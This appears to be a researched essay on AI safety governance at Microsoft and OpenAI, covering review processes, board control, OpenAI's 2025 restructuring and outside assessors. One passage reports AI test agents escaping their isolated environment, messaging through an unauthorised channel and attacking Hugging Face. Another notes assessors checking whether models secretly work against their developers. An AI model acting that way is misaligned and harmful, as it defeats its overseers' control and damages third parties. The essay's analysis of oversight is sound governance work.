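Microsoft's system for reviewing AI was larger than OpenAI's and in some respects better established. The second version of its Responsible AI Standard, dated June 2022, required product teams to write an assessment of a system's likely effects and meet goals such as telling users what it can and cannot do. An Office of Responsible AI worked with designated staff in the product groups to apply the rules, and a Responsible AI Council of senior people dealt with difficult cases. Microsoft wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 of its employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Since 2018 it had also run an AI Red Team, independent of the product groups, that attacked Microsoft's own systems to find faults.

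The reviews sometimes led Microsoft to drop a product. When it published the new Standard in 2022, it announced that it would withdraw facial-analysis tools that were supposed to detect people's emotions.

But Microsoft had designed this system mainly for products. In its paper for the British government, it wrote that it worked closely with OpenAI on frontier models (the most capable ones), and it asked officials to read its answers together with OpenAI's. It was still preparing to arrange outside testing for powerful models it "may" train itself. Broadly, OpenAI examined the dangers of a new model, while Microsoft examined what could go wrong when customers used it. Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's people to examine new models for dangers as well as to build them.

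Brad Smith and Kevin Scott chaired the council. If Altman's team had wanted to release a model that others at Microsoft thought unsafe, the dispute could have reached these two executives, who had just helped recruit the team at enormous expense.

Microsoft had also cut one of its own safety teams that year. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. Platformer quoted a recording of a meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that Nadella and Scott were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft replied that it had been adding people to this kind of work in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI.

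Both accounts may be true. Microsoft's reviews continued after the layoffs, so its safety work did not end. But the layoffs show that managers did not have to ask anyone outside the company before removing a team that slowed products down.

The voluntary White House commitments would have carried over most easily, because both companies had made them. Most of the specific promises about models covered only those more powerful than any already on the market, which would have included the next large model Altman's team built. Microsoft also supported an international licensing system for highly capable models, but governments did not create one, so its support would not have limited the new team.

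### No known safety terms for Microsoft RAI Inc.

No published document contains a charter, a safety board or any other safety term for the subsidiary Microsoft prepared, and its only published connection with safety is the word "Responsible" in its name. Smith's message to Altman about the subsidiary covered only practical steps to "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Nadella's post on X welcoming Altman the next night spoke of "setting a new pace for innovation".

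Microsoft may have had other documents, but they probably did not include a safety charter for the subsidiary. Microsoft was a defendant in a trial about whether it had helped to betray OpenAI's mission, and such a charter would have been useful evidence. The lawyers had prepared the papers in little more than a day, and Altman's team might have negotiated safety terms later. Murati and Sutskever would have had considerable bargaining power in the first few weeks, before they signed contracts.

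Even so, terms in the subsidiary's own articles would have been weak. Washington State lets the directors of a "social purpose corporation" weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but the company's name must include that term or its initials. "Microsoft RAI Inc." includes neither, so it was probably an ordinary corporation. As its only shareholder, Microsoft could also have replaced the directors or rewritten the articles at any time. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Anadarko v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988) that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the interests of the parent company, and courts in other states often follow Delaware on such questions.

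Microsoft would have faced a real check only if it had given an outsider some power that it could not take back. Unilever gave roughly that kind of power to an independent board when it bought Ben & Jerry's, but still managed to bypass the board.

### How Microsoft's approach has developed

Microsoft has since written its own rules for the part of safety governance that it left to OpenAI in 2023. In its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft committed to checking its most capable models for three dangerous abilities: helping people make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous action. It rates each risk from low to critical and promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. Senior executives, or people they appoint, make the final decision.

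Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman in November 2025, days after its new contract with OpenAI freed it to pursue AGI alone. The team's stated aim is to build advanced AI that remains under human control, according to *OpenAI*, GeekWire's page of news summaries. Suleyman told Bloomberg in December that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape its control.

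The newest document is a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Microsoft published in September 2026 for its own models. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down, put human control ahead of completing its task, and fail at the task rather than work around a rule. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

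The framework serves much the same purpose as the policy that OpenAI's Preparedness team was writing in 2023, and Suleyman's promise partly resembles the Charter's. But both are company policy, which Microsoft's management can change. They are also weak evidence of how Microsoft would have treated OpenAI's staff in 2023, because Microsoft wrote them after at least another year of public pressure over AI safety. However, Microsoft might have needed such rules sooner if it had suddenly employed 700 people from OpenAI.

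### Whether Microsoft would have been a more accountable home

The work would arguably have been better supervised at Microsoft. As a listed company, Microsoft must publish audited accounts and tell investors about material risks. It also has a full-time legal department and enough money to be worth suing. OpenAI's independent directors were part-timers. They learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and McCauley learned of the India test by chance. The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell, McCauley and an expert on nonprofit governance all suggested at the trial that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Musk's side had an obvious interest in that testimony, but if it is right, the staff would have been leaving supervision that was already failing.

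Employees might also have found it easier to speak up at Microsoft. Warren and Trahan wrote that OpenAI's staff appeared to have made their safety concerns public only after products were released, and they blamed exit agreements that put departing employees' equity at risk. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A Microsoft researcher could have relied on that protection if the company had misled investors about a model's safety, but not if managers had openly decided to take a large risk.

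Microsoft's security record in 2023 was poor, although its long experience of defending data centres should have made it especially good at protecting model weights from theft. Chinese hackers broke into its email service in the spring and summer and read the messages of senior American officials. A federal review board later called the company's security culture "inadequate". Russian hackers began another attack in late November, almost as the crisis ended, and got into the email accounts of some of Microsoft's senior leaders.

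A more basic objection is that shareholders and regulators mostly hold a company to account for losing money or breaking a rule, and in 2023 hardly any American rule covered the danger of a very capable model. Someone would have had to decide in advance that a profitable, legal project was too dangerous to continue. OpenAI's directors had a duty to make that decision if the mission required it, and the independent directors held no equity that would lose value as a result. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could also hold them to the charity's purpose, but would have had no such power over a division of Microsoft. At Microsoft the decision would have been Nadella's, and in January 2023 he had texted Altman to urge OpenAI to start charging for ChatGPT soon.

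Critics could call this legal check worthless by then, but a weak board can be strengthened. A commentator in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* wrote that the nonprofit "firewall" could not withstand "raw money power", which is a fair description of how the crisis ended. Still, OpenAI could have given its directors their own staff, a right to see safety reviews, and more experienced colleagues. If the work had moved to Microsoft, there would have been no nonprofit board to strengthen, and Microsoft's shareholders would have had no reason to hand control of their most valuable research to a charity.

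Microsoft would probably have handled everyday harms, such as a leak of personal data or a biased product, at least as well as OpenAI, despite the troubled launch of Bing's chatbot. It would have been worse than OpenAI if somebody ever needed to halt the work altogether. How much that matters depends on how likely such a need was, and on whether OpenAI's directors would have handled it better than they handled Altman's firing.

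## What happened to the same safeguards after Altman returned

OpenAI's staff stayed, but many of the safeguards they would have left behind by moving to Microsoft were later removed or changed. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had lost three of the four directors who fired Altman, disbanded the Superalignment team and dropped the profit cap. It had also added a board committee that could stop the release of a model and made written promises to two state attorneys general.

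### The WilmerHale review

The new board first had to find out whether the old board had been right about Altman. On 8 December 2023, a special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which partly vindicated both sides.

WilmerHale found that the old directors acted within their discretion and described their reasons accurately in public. They expected the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. But WilmerHale also found that they rushed the decision, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to answer. The special committee expressed full confidence in him, and he rejoined the board.

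According to the summary, the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" but from a loss of trust. But a director with no complaint about a particular product can still object that the chief executive misinforms the board about how the company checks its products. Some of the episodes that cost Altman the directors' trust were of this kind, such as the Bing test in India. OpenAI released only the summary, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale separated safety concerns from a loss of trust.

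The board also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee responsible for OpenAI's mission. These changes were sensible, but none of them would have helped a board whose staff were threatening to leave.

### The end of the Superalignment team and the people who left

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, days after its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned, and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever instead wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

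Fortune reported later that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% of its computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. Leike's complaint supports the claim that the team was short of computing power, but not the 20% figure. OpenAI could have answered that the pledge ran for four years and that most of the computing was still to come, but it closed the team after ten months.

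Other safety staff gave varied reasons for leaving:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.
- John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the alignment work, left for Anthropic in August. He wanted to concentrate on alignment, and wrote that lack of support at OpenAI was not the reason.
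- Miles Brundage, who advised on readiness for AGI, left in October. He wanted more freedom to publish, and thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready.
- Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards, writing that some of the changes of the past year had unsettled her.

Schulman's statement is evidence that not everyone left in protest, although someone joining a competitor also has reasons to part politely. The pattern has continued, though. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page from late 2026, lists four dissolved safety teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Dissolving a team does not necessarily end its work, but it removes a group whose main job was to raise safety concerns and the leader who could take them to the top of the company.

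### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks after the Superalignment team closed. Altman was initially a member but left that September, when the committee became independent and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

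The committee has used this power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, quotes the transcript and credits OpenAI for this, though it is sharply critical elsewhere. Kolter did not publicly identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. Still, this safeguard looks stronger than anything the old directors had, since there is no public record of the 2023 board delaying a model.

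Events in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in it. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but decided it did not need to stop them. The company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

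It is not public whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. Its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it could have asked. But a handful of part-time directors can review a planned release much more easily than they can follow what thousands of agents are doing in a test on a holiday weekend. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff of its own to help the committee.

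### The 2025 change of ownership and control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its nonprofit from the business. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would then have done charitable work with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, and OpenAI changed its plan. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business.

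The attorneys general attached conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of stock called Class N, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and has an approval right over the company's actions on safety. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
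- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a change in the company's mission.

Delaware secured much the same terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Neither state's conditions concern OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft.

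The California wording describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them, so other shareholders may have some say in removals. The Foundation keeps control only as long as it holds the Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up.

The best-documented breakdown of OpenAI's ownership is from October 2025. The American Bazaar reported that the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI has since raised more money, which has probably reduced the Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages somewhat. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion.

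### What the nonprofit gained and lost with the profit cap

Investors now own ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion at the time of the restructuring, compared with the $92 billion cap set in 2023. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because one is a market value and the other is a limit on payments over many years, but they show that the cap might eventually have cost Microsoft money.

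OpenAI argues that the new arrangement serves the mission better, because the Foundation's stake grows as the company succeeds. Whether that is true depends on how well the company does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors could take the first $500 billion and the nonprofit received everything above it:

| Total that OpenAI pays its owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
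|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

A fixed stake gives the nonprofit money sooner, and more of it than the cap would have if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company. But OpenAI's founders designed the cap for the case where the company came to dominate the economy, and in that case the nonprofit would have received far more under the cap.

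OpenAI is clearly right that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, is now rich. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) carries the New York Times' report on its size. The Foundation has promised $25 billion, initially for health and for technical work on AI risks. It has been slow to start, giving about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026, it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

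The Foundation does not supervise an AI company by funding medical research. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety". The Foundation could change this. Under the California terms, the company must supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles disputes about what is reasonable. If the committee is short of staff, the Foundation's directors have been able to get it more.

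### Whether the board could fire Altman again

The Foundation's board had 11 members in late 2026. Judging by OpenAI's announcements, they were Taylor, who chairs it, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, the lawyer Nicole Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and three people who joined that year. Two of the newcomers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, run banks. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported their appointments in July. Apart from Altman, D'Angelo is the only director left from November 2023.

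The third newcomer is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed in September. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He is not an obvious ally of management, since he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

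Christiano and Kolter are the only two directors who do not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met California's condition but calls it the bare minimum. California's wording is a little stricter, since it refers to a "current" director. Read literally, it means that one of the directors serving in October 2025 should have left the company's board.

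In 2023, four of the board's six votes were enough to remove Altman, and the independent directors held no equity. A simple majority now requires six of 11 votes, and according to Not For Private Gain, most of the directors have business ties to OpenAI or its sector. Vélez's and Vince's banks are OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI, and *OpenAI Report Card* reports that D'Angelo owns part of Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

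The rule that directors must consider only the mission applies to safety and security, so it would also not clearly have covered the 2023 firing. The old board fired Altman for a lack of candour, and WilmerHale concluded that product safety was not the reason. On any other question, the directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance its purpose against shareholders' interests. Foundation directors still owe their duty to the mission, so they could in principle replace the company's board and have the new one dismiss Altman. However, nine of the 11 sit on both boards and would first have to overrule their own decision.

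The nonprofit tried to impose its values on the business in November 2023, with serious consequences, and Kolter's committee has since delayed two models. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen therefore overstated the case when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed those values (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Critics are right, however, that although the nonprofit has more formal power over individual releases than it had in 2023, its directors are less likely to confront the chief executive.

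A stock-market listing could add to the pressure. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had filed confidentially for one in June. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's approval right would remain in place after a listing.

### Outside assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

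| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

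These are short pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

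Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But OpenAI may not demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly how any restriction limited its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

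Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. Four groups of specialist assessors with access to unreleased models can discover much more than the two directors could. But the assessors can't stop a release, and OpenAI sets the terms on which they return.

### How much the crisis was responsible

OpenAI's commercial pressures were older than the crisis. Microsoft and OpenAI were already short of computing power, and the 2023 terms already provided for Microsoft's cap to rise every year. The changes since then have different causes, as far as the evidence allows a judgement:

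| Change | Probable main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Departure of the directors who fired Altman | The crisis | It was a term of the settlement, except in D'Angelo's case |
| End of the Superalignment team | Both | Sutskever lost his standing in the company, but computing was scarce anyway |
| End of the profit cap | Commercial pressure | OpenAI needed far more capital than it could easily raise with a cap |
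| Weaker AGI exclusion | Commercial pressure | OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure |
| Safety and Security Committee | Unclear | The board created it amid public criticism of the safety departures |

The Superalignment team is the hardest case to judge. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months, which points to the period after Altman's return. But he also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time".

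The evidence is clearer for the profit cap. Reuters reported that investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. Investors would probably have wanted similar terms even if the board had never fired Altman, but the crisis may have made those terms easier to get because the directors most likely to resist had left.

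The harm a move to Microsoft would have done is more fairly judged against what OpenAI became than against OpenAI as it stood in November 2023, which was not going to last. The loss of the Superalignment team's computing pledge hardly counts against the move, since the team lost it anyway. The loss of the profit cap counts for less than it seemed to, but it still counts, because the nonprofit got about a quarter of the company in exchange and would have got nothing from work done at Microsoft.

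A move to Microsoft would have affected the nonprofit's control more than any other safeguard. That control has weakened, but two state attorneys general could still insist on it in 2025 because the staff and the technology were still inside an organisation that a charity controlled. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is now investigating the Hugging Face attack. If Altman's team had been working for Microsoft, the state could still have investigated a crime or a breach of its AI laws, but not whether a charity's directors had put their mission first.
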